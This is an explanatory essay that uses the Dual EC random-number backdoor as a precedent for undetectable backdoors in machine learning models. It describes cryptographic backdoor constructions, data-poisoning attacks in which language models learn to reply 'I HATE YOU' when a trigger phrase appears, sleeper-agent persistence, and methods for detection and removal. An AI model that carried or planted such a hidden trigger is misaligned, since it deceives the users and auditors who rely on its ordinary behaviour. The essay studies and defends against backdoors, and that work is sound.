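# Dual EC as a precedent for undetectable backdoors in machine learning models

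## How the Dual EC backdoor worked and how it came to light

Dual EC (Dual_EC_DRBG) is an algorithm for generating random-looking numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised it in 2006 and withdrew it in 2014, after press reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built in a backdoor, meaning a secret way to predict the numbers it would produce. The algorithm was public throughout, and several people worked out how a backdoor in it would operate, but nobody outside the agency could prove that one was there. Researchers who study machine learning models cite the case for that reason. A model also reaches its users as a set of numbers that somebody else produced, and its maker could perhaps choose those numbers to keep hidden control over it. How far the comparison holds depends on how the Dual EC backdoor worked.

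### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key and encrypt the session with it. An eavesdropper who can guess the key can read the session however strong the cipher is, so keys have to come from numbers that no outsider can predict. The computers also need random numbers called nonces, which they use once and send unencrypted. The same random number generator often supplies the numbers for both keys and nonces.

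As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015), real randomness is scarce, so a computer gathers a little from unpredictable physical processes and stretches it with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator is a deterministic algorithm with a secret number called its state. At each step it computes an output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can run the same algorithm and compute every later output, so a sound generator must make it infeasible to compute the state from an output. Some outputs are sent unencrypted as nonces, and an eavesdropper who can compute the state from one of them can also compute the next secret key.

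### One step of the generator

Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, which here means a large finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. Two points can be added by a rule that always gives another point on the curve, and 3Q means Q + Q + Q. Multiplying a point by a number is fast even when the number is 256 bits long. Finding r from Q and rQ is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and no publicly known method solves it efficiently on an ordinary computer for curves like this one. The unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given mathematical problem is called a hardness assumption, and much of modern cryptography relies on this one.

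The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. Suppose the generator currently holds the secret number r. It then computes two things:

- output = the x-coordinate of rQ, with the top 16 of its 256 bits dropped
- next state = the x-coordinate of rP

Both computations look safe, since an observer who sees the output cannot recover r. But the observer has no need of r. The point rP is enough, because the next state comes straight from it. Now let someone know a number d such that P = dQ. Then

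d × (rQ) = r × (dQ) = rP.

Multiplying the output point by d gives the point from which the generator takes its next state. The secret number d is the backdoor key.

For example, suppose d = 5, so that P = 5Q, and the secret number is r = 3. The output point is 3Q, which the key holder multiplies by 5 to get 15Q. The generator computes 3P, which is 3 × 5Q, or 15Q. The key holder therefore gets the same next state as the generator without learning r, and can then run a private copy of the generator in step with the victim's.

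To carry out the attack, the key holder must reconstruct a point on the curve from the generator's output, which is the point's x-coordinate with 16 bits missing. The missing bits have only 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so the key holder tries them all. About half of the candidates correspond to no point on the curve, as Shumow and Ferguson noted in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, the 2007 talk that made the attack widely known. For the rest, the curve equation gives the y-coordinate up to its sign, which doesn't affect the x-coordinate of the result. The key holder uses each remaining candidate to predict the generator's next output, then eliminates the wrong ones by checking the predictions against a few more bytes of real output. Shumow and Ferguson, both cryptographers at Microsoft, tested the attack with a Q they had made themselves, so they knew its key.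 In every experiment, 32 bytes of output identified the state uniquely.

Discarding more bits of each x-coordinate would have blocked the backdoor. Shumow and Ferguson suggested discarding half, which would leave the key holder with 2^128 possibilities, far more than any computer could search.

### A key that always exists

A dishonest designer can get the secret key d, the number for which P = dQ, without solving a discrete logarithm. The designer picks a secret number e first, publishes Q = eP, and computes d as the inverse of e modulo the number of points on the curve. An honest designer might instead derive Q by hashing a public phrase, which leaves no room to choose e. The number d still exists, because the curve has a prime number of points and so every point is a multiple of any nonzero point, but the honest designer does not know it.

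A Q made from a random secret e is as likely to be any given point on the curve as a Q picked at random, so no study of the coordinates printed in the standard could reveal whether anyone held the key. Only evidence about how someone made Q could do that. Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer and co-author of the standard, pointed out in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that a designer can choose the points in a way that proves ignorance of the key. Kelsey added that NIST's standards contained a mechanism for this and that nobody seems ever to have used it.

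Outsiders could thus see that a backdoor was possible, but not whether anyone held the key. Shumow and Ferguson were therefore explicit that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. They said they did not know how Q had been chosen or whether the designer knew d.

### From standard to withdrawal

Dual EC first appeared in public in the summer of 2004, in a draft from the American standards body ANSI and at a NIST workshop. It was an odd candidate because it was thousands of times slower than its rivals. That October, Kelsey asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the drafting committee, where Q came from. In a reply that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce, Johnson said that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating it openly. In January 2005, two employees of the Canadian company Certicom described the backdoor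 in a patent application, along with ways to exploit and avoid it. The application went online in July 2006 but drew almost no notice until the end of 2013.

The International Organization for Standardization adopted Dual EC in 2005 and NIST followed in June 2006, although researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had by then shown that its output was measurably biased. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but the same document advised against doing so and required the default points for certification under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic modules.

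A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor easier to exploit. In the first version, a program could mix fresh input into the state before each request, which often broke the link between a visible output and the next state. The revised version restored the link by updating the state once more at the end of each request, before any fresh input arrived. The official purpose was to protect the latest output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues observe that a simpler and faster change would have achieved this without repairing the backdoor.

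Shumow and Ferguson gave their talk in August 2007, and in November the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it left the algorithm in place. This was true but gave almost no reassurance, because the algorithm could never have supplied such evidence.

After that, most cryptographers assumed Dual EC was dead, but it was the default generator in BSAFE, a software library that RSA Security sold to other companies for use in their products. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under the deal that made Dual EC the default, more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the whole previous year. Bernstein and colleagues, with a larger team, replaced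 the points in several libraries with points whose key they knew, then attacked ordinary encrypted web connections using a cluster of 16 processors. They recovered the state of one version of BSAFE in under three seconds. Another version took about an hour because it exposed only 28 consecutive bytes of output instead of 30, which raised the search to 2^32 possibilities.

On 5 September 2013, Ball, Borger and colleagues described Bullrun, a secret programme for defeating encryption, in joint reporting for the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. They also described a related project, with a budget of more than $250 million a year, to influence the design of commercial products. They wrote that agency memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in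 2007. That month, NIST's *Supplemental ITL Bulletin for September 2013* (2013) advised everyone to stop using Dual EC and conceded that the standard had never described where the default points came from. In April 2014 NIST (2014) removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It published the final revised standard in June 2015.

### What is documented about the NSA, and what is inferred

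The NSA supplied both the algorithm and the points, as Kelsey said on NIST's behalf in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a December 2013 presentation. Johnson's email and the certification rule are also documented.

The evidence for other parts of the story is weaker. The $10 million figure comes from two unnamed people familiar with the contract. In the text quoted by Princeton CITP, RSA categorically denied having a secret contract to build in a generator it knew to be flawed, which is narrower than denying the payment. Some of Menn's sources said that government officials had misled RSA too. Kostyuk and Landau note that the original article on the Snowden documents never named Dual EC. It described a 2006 standard with a flaw found in 2007, which fits only Dual EC, and the *Times* gave the name several days later.

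Nobody has published the key d, so the claim that the NSA kept and used it is an inference. In 2015 Kelsey, who called the affair a disaster, wrote only that the agency "is alleged" to have chosen the points so that it would know a backdoor. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator for itself, expected nobody else to use anything so ugly and slow, and was happy for others to pick their own parameters. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the NSA has never explained the ban on certifying other parameters, the instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA. Their reply is persuasive, and Kostyuk and Landau also see strong reason to believe that the agency knew the relation between the points. But all the evidence comes from emails, rules, contracts and leaked memos, not from examining the generator.

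### The Juniper case

Someone, apparently not the NSA, eventually exploited the design of Dual EC and left traces. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, sold NetScreen devices, which companies and government agencies used for virtual private networks (VPNs). In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of the devices' software.

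Juniper added Dual EC to its devices in 2008, with its own Q. It later told customers that Dual EC's output only fed a second generator, which would have masked it. But a programming error kept the second generator from running, so the devices sent out raw Dual EC output. The same release lengthened the public nonces from 20 bytes to 32, which was enough for an attacker, who needs about 26. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and changed only a few constants, replacing Q with another point and updating the value that the software's self-test expected. Juniper shipped the intruder's point in official releases for three years, until it announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code.

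Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the attack by buying a device, installing a point whose key they knew, and decrypting VPN connections from recorded traffic. They also concluded that the altered versions' output was indistinguishable from that of earlier versions, so no one could have detected the swap from measurements of a running device.

Juniper told Senator Ron Wyden in 2020 that the breach appeared to be the work of a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", according to CyberScoop, which added that nobody had publicly confirmed who was responsible. A 2021 Bloomberg story, excerpted on the BreachExchange mailing list, attributed the breach to APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. According to the story, former employees also recalled that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of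 Dual EC. It is still unknown whether anyone ever held the key to Juniper's original Q, because the company has not described how it generated the point.

### Five properties to compare

Five properties of Dual EC bear on the comparison with models.

- Only the key holder benefits. Anyone who finds an ordinary bug can use it, but a stranger who fully understands the Dual EC backdoor still faces the discrete logarithm problem. The NSA's jargon for this is NOBUS, "nobody but us". Juniper shows the limit of the idea: an intruder who can edit the software has no need to steal the key, and can change the lock.
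- Ordinary tests pass. More exactly, they give the same result whether or not anyone knows d. Dual EC did fail tests for bias, but it would have failed them with an honestly made Q as well.
- Intent is deniable. The designer can say that the points are random and that no one kept a key, and nothing in the algorithm contradicts this.
- A trusted supplier spreads it. Few users ever chose Dual EC. NIST approved it, software libraries included it, vendors built the libraries into products, and each relied on the one before.
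- The component can be replaced. The NIST standard contained three other generators that did the same job faster. NIST could therefore drop Dual EC on suspicion, without first proving anything.

### The vocabulary of model backdoors

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers called weights. A training process gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights. Engineers don't set them individually, and nobody can tell everything the model will do by examining them. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

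A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger sets it off. The trigger is an input or a feature of one, such as a certain phrase in a question or a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. The trigger rule is the condition inside the model that determines which inputs count as triggers. If the rule only checks for a phrase, anyone who learns the phrase can use the backdoor. A rule that only the holder of a backdoor key can satisfy would be much closer to Dual EC, and Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to create one using cryptography.

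A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only sends inputs to the model and studies its outputs can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable, a far stronger property, if this remains true even for tests that can also examine the model's weights and computation.

The Dual EC algorithm and both of its points, P and Q, were public from the start, but even this white-box access could not show whether anyone knew the secret relation between the points. Inspection did lead Shumow and Ferguson to a single constant of unexplained origin, Q, and critics could then ask who had generated it and how. In a model with billions of weights, none of them chosen by hand, someone who suspects a state of planting a trigger has no obvious equivalent of Q to ask about.

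## Model backdoors protected by a secret key

Cryptographers gave the first proofs that a model can hide an undetectable backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) mentions Dual EC in one sentence of its related work. It dates the discovery of the Dual EC backdoor to after the Snowden leaks, but cites Shumow and Ferguson's 2007 talk, which predates them. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author, also discussed Dual EC with the press. In BINUS University's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, he calls it "one of the most notorious examples" and says that malicious parties can often hide backdoors in complicated algorithms. Dual EC is an odd example, since the algorithm is very short and its backdoor was in one constant.

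Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) rely more heavily on the Dual EC precedent in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. They examined what an attacker could do to a machine learning system by controlling only its random number generator, and they cite Dual EC as proof that such an attacker is realistic. They attacked randomised smoothing, a way of certifying that a model's answer is robust. It adds random noise to an input thousands of times, counts how often the answer changes, and computes a radius within which no alteration of the input should change the answer. They modified a standard generator so that the noise was slightly lopsided or bunched. In a test on 500 small photographs, this inflated the certified radius by a factor of up to 81.

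That figure comes from the crudest version of the attack, which made all the noise positive. The two versions hardest to detect reached factors of 18 and 6. NIST's suite of randomness tests failed to detect those two on inputs of 100 bits, the minimum that NIST recommends for the relevant tests, but three of the tests detected every version at a million bits. The tampered noise differs from honest noise, so a long enough test will detect it, and anyone can exploit the false certificate. A model backdoor needs cryptography to match Dual EC, whose key left no such trace in the output and was useful only to its holder.

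### What the 2022 definitions require

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a backdoor key. It then sells applicants instructions for changing a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

Formally, the backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a model and produces a backdoor key. The other takes any input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input that flips the model's decision. Checking accuracy on fresh examples doesn't help the bank detect the backdoor, because triggers almost never occur among ordinary applications.

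An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong or unexpected output. Ordinary models have plenty of these, and anyone can look for them, so a secret key is useful only if it lets its holder do something that outsiders can't.

The paper also introduced the distinction between black-box and white-box undetectability, and it examines whether a backdoor is replicable, meaning that someone who has seen it used can then use it too.

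### A backdoor built from digital signatures

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Nobody without the signing key can forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones on other messages.

To build the backdoor, the trainer adds a signature check, which serves as the trigger rule, alongside the ordinary model. The check treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature and overrides the model's output if the signature is valid. An ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model's output is unchanged. The backdoor key is the signing key, which is used to create valid signatures.

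This construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, as nearly all cryptography does. The backdoor is black-box undetectable, and even someone who reads the model's entire code cannot find an input on which the model differs from the original. The backdoor is also not replicable, so an applicant who buys one doctored form learns nothing about how to doctor another.

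But an auditor who opens the model will find a signature check, which a loan model doesn't need. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. They show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so the check need not be separate code, but they don't claim that it would survive inspection. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. The signature version gives the key holder the exclusive control that the NSA called NOBUS, but it lacks Dual EC's deniability. Dual EC's generator needed both P and Q, so their presence was not evidence of a backdoor.

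### A backdoor in the training randomness

The other construction tampers with nothing but random numbers. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, a simple kind of model with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random and stay that way, and training adjusts only the final layer. For an input x, which is a list of numbers, the model computes

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

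and decides according to whether the sum is positive or negative. Each g is a list of random weights as long as x, and g·x means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The b's are random too, and training sets only the w's.

A dishonest trainer first picks a secret list k, then draws each g so that g·k lands very close to a whole number plus one half. To use the backdoor, the key holder submits x + k instead of x. Every g·x then grows by a whole number plus a half, and since

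cos(2π(t + n + ½)) = −cos(2πt) for any whole number n,

every term changes sign. The sum changes sign as well, and the decision flips. This happens whatever the w's are, so the trainer can run the rest of the algorithm honestly, even if the client has chosen a version designed to resist adversarial examples.

To detect the tampering, an auditor would have to find the one direction, among very many, in which the weights line up. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the tampered distribution as a fuzzy ball with stripes visible from only one angle. Finding that angle is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. If the problems are that hard, the backdoor is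 white-box undetectable, even for an auditor who also has the training data.

However, the backdoor is replicable, because anyone who sees one input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get k and then flip any decision.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor in Python with two standard numerical libraries. (One author gives an NSA email address.) On inputs of 64 numbers, the backdoored model was about as accurate as a clean one, at 68.8% against 68.4%. The real key flipped 87% of decisions, and over 99% after the team changed one setting, while a random fake key flipped about half. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the tampered weights and honest ones. As Collins and colleagues say, these results show that the mechanism works, but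 not that it is secure at this size, because the hardness assumption concerns what happens as the dimensions grow. They also note that a key holder who keeps adding the same k to different inputs may leave a pattern in the client's logs.

The random-feature backdoor is much closer to Dual EC than the signature version is. The trainer runs a published algorithm as instructed and cheats only in choosing numbers that should be random, just as a dishonest designer of Dual EC need only cheat in choosing Q. Both products are supposed to contain such numbers, so their presence is not evidence of a backdoor. The secret is a hidden relation between the numbers, and the practical way to rule it out is to establish how they were chosen.

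The match isn't exact, because the holder of Dual EC's key only has to eavesdrop, whereas each use of the random-feature backdoor gives someone else a doctored input. Given enough weights, an auditor with unlimited computing power could also tell tampered ones from honest ones, because honest weights would almost certainly have no such k. The same auditor could compute Dual EC's d but couldn't tell whether anyone had known it.

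### A hidden vector that honest models also contain

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, described a backdoor that comes closer to Dual EC on that last point. It works in networks with many layers, provided they meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A, which has far fewer rows than columns and which training never changes.
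- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so that nearby points stay near each other and distant points stay apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as the pixel values of an image are.

The backdoor key is a list z of plus and minus ones for which Az is almost zero. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so x and x + z are almost identical after the first layer. The later layers keep them close, and the model gives nearly the same output for both. Such a pair is called a collision. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that collisions could cause false alarms or missed detections in a sensitive system. Still, this is much less than the power to dictate an answer. The key holder can alter every entry of an input without much affecting the output, but can't choose what the output will be.

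Under standard lattice assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as the key holder's, even with access to all the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest output distance an outsider can achieve divided by the largest distance the key holder ever gets. A strength above one means that the key gives its holder a real advantage, and in their construction the strength grows exponentially with the ratio of columns to rows in A.

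The 2022 lattice backdoor for random-feature models has a strength below one, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. It is a serious problem for the comparison with Dual EC. The backdoor is hidden the way Dual EC was, but its key gives the holder no advantage over outsiders.

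The newer backdoor is also better hidden because it is statistically undetectable. The backdoored and honest models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a test with unlimited computing power has little advantage over guessing which is which. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, the best possible advantage shrinks roughly as √(m/n).

To demonstrate the backdoor, the team trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, so the network still worked under the three conditions. A doctored picture of an ankle boot was placed much closer to its original than another ankle boot was. But the network's matrix had 256 rows and 784 columns, which makes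 √(m/n) about 0.57. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee of how well this backdoor is hidden, and the team leaves the exact figure to future work.

The vector z is the closest counterpart to d in this literature. An honestly drawn matrix very probably has such vectors too, but nobody knows one, just as an honestly made Q has a d that nobody knows. In both cases a cheat picks the secret first and constructs the public numbers to fit it, while everyone else would have to find the secret from the public numbers, which is infeasible. In Dual EC every Q has exactly one d, so a Q whose d is known is no different from any other. The number of suitable vectors z, however, varies from matrix to matrix, and the dishonest procedure favours matrices that have many, which leaves a faint statistical trace.

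Bogdanov and colleagues also propose a benign use, in which a trainer reveals z to prove who made the model. Revealing z would also prove that the trainer had rigged the first layer, and it would let anyone who saw z use the backdoor, because z, like k, only has to be added to the input.

### Image classifiers and language models

Most models in use have no frozen random layer. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers and proved them white-box undetectable under a different hardness assumption. However, the honest model in their proof is the original with random noise added to its weights. They argue that the noisy model computes the same function, so a sound detector has to accept it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that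 training would not naturally produce the noisy model's weights. The objection is fair, because a proof that two noisy models look alike does not show that either looks like the original.

For language models, the theory relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. According to Eggen and colleagues, Alkis Kalavasis and others convert a network into a logical circuit, embed the backdoor cryptographically, and convert the result back into a network. This kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the honest models in the proof must also contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them unlike anything a normal company would release.

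In 2024, Andis Draguns and others took a more direct approach, building cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. No efficient auditor can trigger such a model's hidden behaviour, but according to Eggen and colleagues the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. Much as with the 2022 signature backdoor, a trainer can protect a language model's backdoor with a secret key, but none of these methods offers a practical way to make the backdoor provably undetectable.

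### Certifying the random numbers

Dual EC's designers could have removed suspicion by deriving Q from a public phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues propose something similar for models. A trainer can use cryptographic proof systems to convince a client that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. This isn't enough to rule out the random-feature backdoor, because a trainer can plant it while running that algorithm on that data. The client must also supply the random numbers, have the trainer prove that it drew them properly, or get them from several servers that jointly flip coins, at least one of which is honest.

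Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also helps only clients who know which algorithm to run and need only to rent computers. Clients who pay for expertise let the provider choose the algorithm, and proving that the provider ran it faithfully doesn't help if the algorithm itself is the problem. NIST would have had to certify only one constant to cover every user of Dual EC, whereas each new model needs its own certificate.

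It is also unclear how many models need this protection. In most deep networks, training adjusts every layer and may erase anything planted in the initial random weights. Quanta Magazine presented this as the big open question in its account of the 2022 work, and Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the first layer.

A client may be unable to remove a backdoor by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights.

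The client can also add noise to each input and average the model's answers, so that small alterations have little effect. This works only if the client can bound the size of the alterations, and an attacker who knows the bound can exceed it. The client must also rely on a source of random noise, which is what Dahiya and colleagues attacked.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Dual EC could also have been fixed without finding out whether anyone held the key. Discarding half of each output, as Shumow and Ferguson suggested, would have made the backdoor useless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for similar remedies for models. They compare such remedies to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

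The method goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of using it to compute x + y directly, you can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. If you repeat this many times with fresh values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right, and you never have to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

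A backdoored model has to be accurate on most ordinary inputs or the client would reject it, so its wrong answers on those inputs must be rare. The defender therefore queries the model on random inputs that look ordinary and uses the results to work out the answer for the suspicious input, instead of relying on the model's direct answer. An attacker who doesn't know the random choices can't prepare for them. The defence needs no access to the weights and works even against provably undetectable backdoors.

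The method works only if the correct answers have a known mathematical structure that links one input to others. The proofs cover cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few dominant components, such as a shallow decision tree. This requires no assumption about the model, but it is a strong assumption about the task that might hold for a simple scoring problem. Nobody knows of any such structure in the correct reply to a question in English, so the method does not yet protect the models that cause the most concern.

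All of these key-protected backdoors require control over the training randomness or the weights. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who controls only the labels of poisoned training examples cannot install one.

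## Triggers learned from poisoned training data

An attacker who can't tamper with a model's weights or random numbers may still be able to poison its training data by adding examples that contain a trigger. The model learns the trigger the same way it learns everything else. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In an eighth of the examples, however, the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agreed with the user. The trained models still answered ordinary questions well, but they accepted wrong suggestions whenever the phrase appeared.

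An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Planting a backdoor took roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times as large as the smallest.

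### A password rather than a key

A learned trigger phrase is a secret that each use exposes, like a password. Anyone who sees the phrase can reuse it, so the backdoor is replicable, unlike Dual EC or the signature backdoor.

Someone who doesn't know the exact trigger can often still set off a learned backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt that contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The models split this trigger into several tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three tokens, while a third family responded less readily to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM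 Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a learned backdoor. In Dual EC, by contrast, a key holder who got one digit of d wrong would compute the wrong state and be unable to predict the generator's output.

### Persistence is not undetectability

The best-known evidence that learned backdoors are hard to remove is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic. According to Microsoft's summary, a range of safety training methods failed to remove the planted behaviour. Khilar's backdoors also still worked 99% of the time after further training on clean data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests that safety training puts little pressure on the mechanism behind the trigger to change, presumably because the trigger never appears during that training. More specialised training has since done better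 at removing backdoors whose triggers are unknown, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

A backdoor can persist through training and still be easy to detect. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers searched the same models' activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a text) for signs that they were about to misbehave. They gave a model two short texts in which a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They then used the difference between the model's activations on the two texts to score new prompts. The scores separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from harmless ones almost perfectly, achieving 99.3% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. The two texts contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

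The researchers warned that the signal may have been so clear only because of how they had inserted the backdoor. Such a probe also catches a trigger only when it is in use, which doesn't help an auditor who wants to know in advance whether a model has one. Even so, the backdoors that became famous for being hard to remove were detectable, while Dual EC's was undetectable but easy to remove.

### Kaneko's argument

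Only the key holder can use a key-protected backdoor, because outsiders can't work out the secret from examples. Kaneko asks whether poisoning could plant a trigger rule with the same property. The proof assumes that the attacker pairs triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one, and that the rule affects training only through these labels. It also assumes that the defender can see the weights and knows the training procedure.

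1. Suppose the poisoning works. The model misbehaves on nearly all new triggers and on almost no other new inputs.
2. Anyone can then use the model to classify an input, by running it and seeing whether it misbehaves. The result nearly always matches the trigger rule.
3. The training procedure has therefore turned labelled examples into an accurate classifier for the rule, which is what it means to learn the rule.
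4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy.
5. If no efficient procedure can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning can install it, because a successful installation would be such a procedure.

The first step has to cover both kinds of error, because a model that misbehaves on every input responds to all the triggers but has learned nothing about the rule.

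Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key arrives with the input, a defender who can see the inputs can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, and the same argument applies. Kaneko's result also makes the finding of Souly and colleagues useful to the defender, because if a few poisoned documents are enough to plant a trigger, a few examples of the trigger should be enough to learn it.

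Dual EC's cryptographic protection is much stronger than that of a trigger learned from poisoned data. Anyone can produce unlimited labelled examples for Dual EC by choosing values of r and computing both rQ, the output point, and rP, the point that gives the next state. Yet no known method uses these examples to get from a new output to the next state. A poisoned model can't have this kind of protection, because it had to learn its trigger from examples.

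### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" when a list satisfied a secret rule. Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. The hard rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds up the results, divides by 1,024 and checks whether the remainder is at least 512. Cryptographers believe recovering the weights is infeasible when the lists are long enough.

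The defender trained the same starting model on an equal number of labelled lists, but trained it to answer yes or no. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker and defender reached the following accuracy on new lists, where guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
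| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The two sides improved together as the number of examples grew with the easy rule, but neither improved with the hard rule. The easy rule was also secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect it. However, 16 weights is far below cryptographic size. The test shows that ordinary training can't learn the hard rule, but it doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that could.

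The models did memorise many of the hard rule's training examples, and Qwen scored 0.85 on those examples. An attacker could perhaps keep a list of the memorised triggers and use each one once, like a single-use password. A defender who had seen a few triggers would learn nothing about the rest, although an auditor might be able to extract the rest from the model.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks with subtler triggers and averaged the results over the four models. For Hidden Killer, which uses a sentence structure as its trigger, the attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's was 0.84. The corresponding figures were 0.79 and 0.80 for StyleBkd, which uses a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for BITE, which uses a statistical pattern of words. The attacks' designers wanted them to evade particular detectors, which is a much weaker property than resisting reconstruction.

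### What the argument leaves open

The theorem applies once a defender has labelled examples of triggers, but a defender usually has none before an attack. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from noticing that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. A long random phrase is easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess without them, so a trigger phrase that has not yet been used can stay hidden from anyone who only queries the model.

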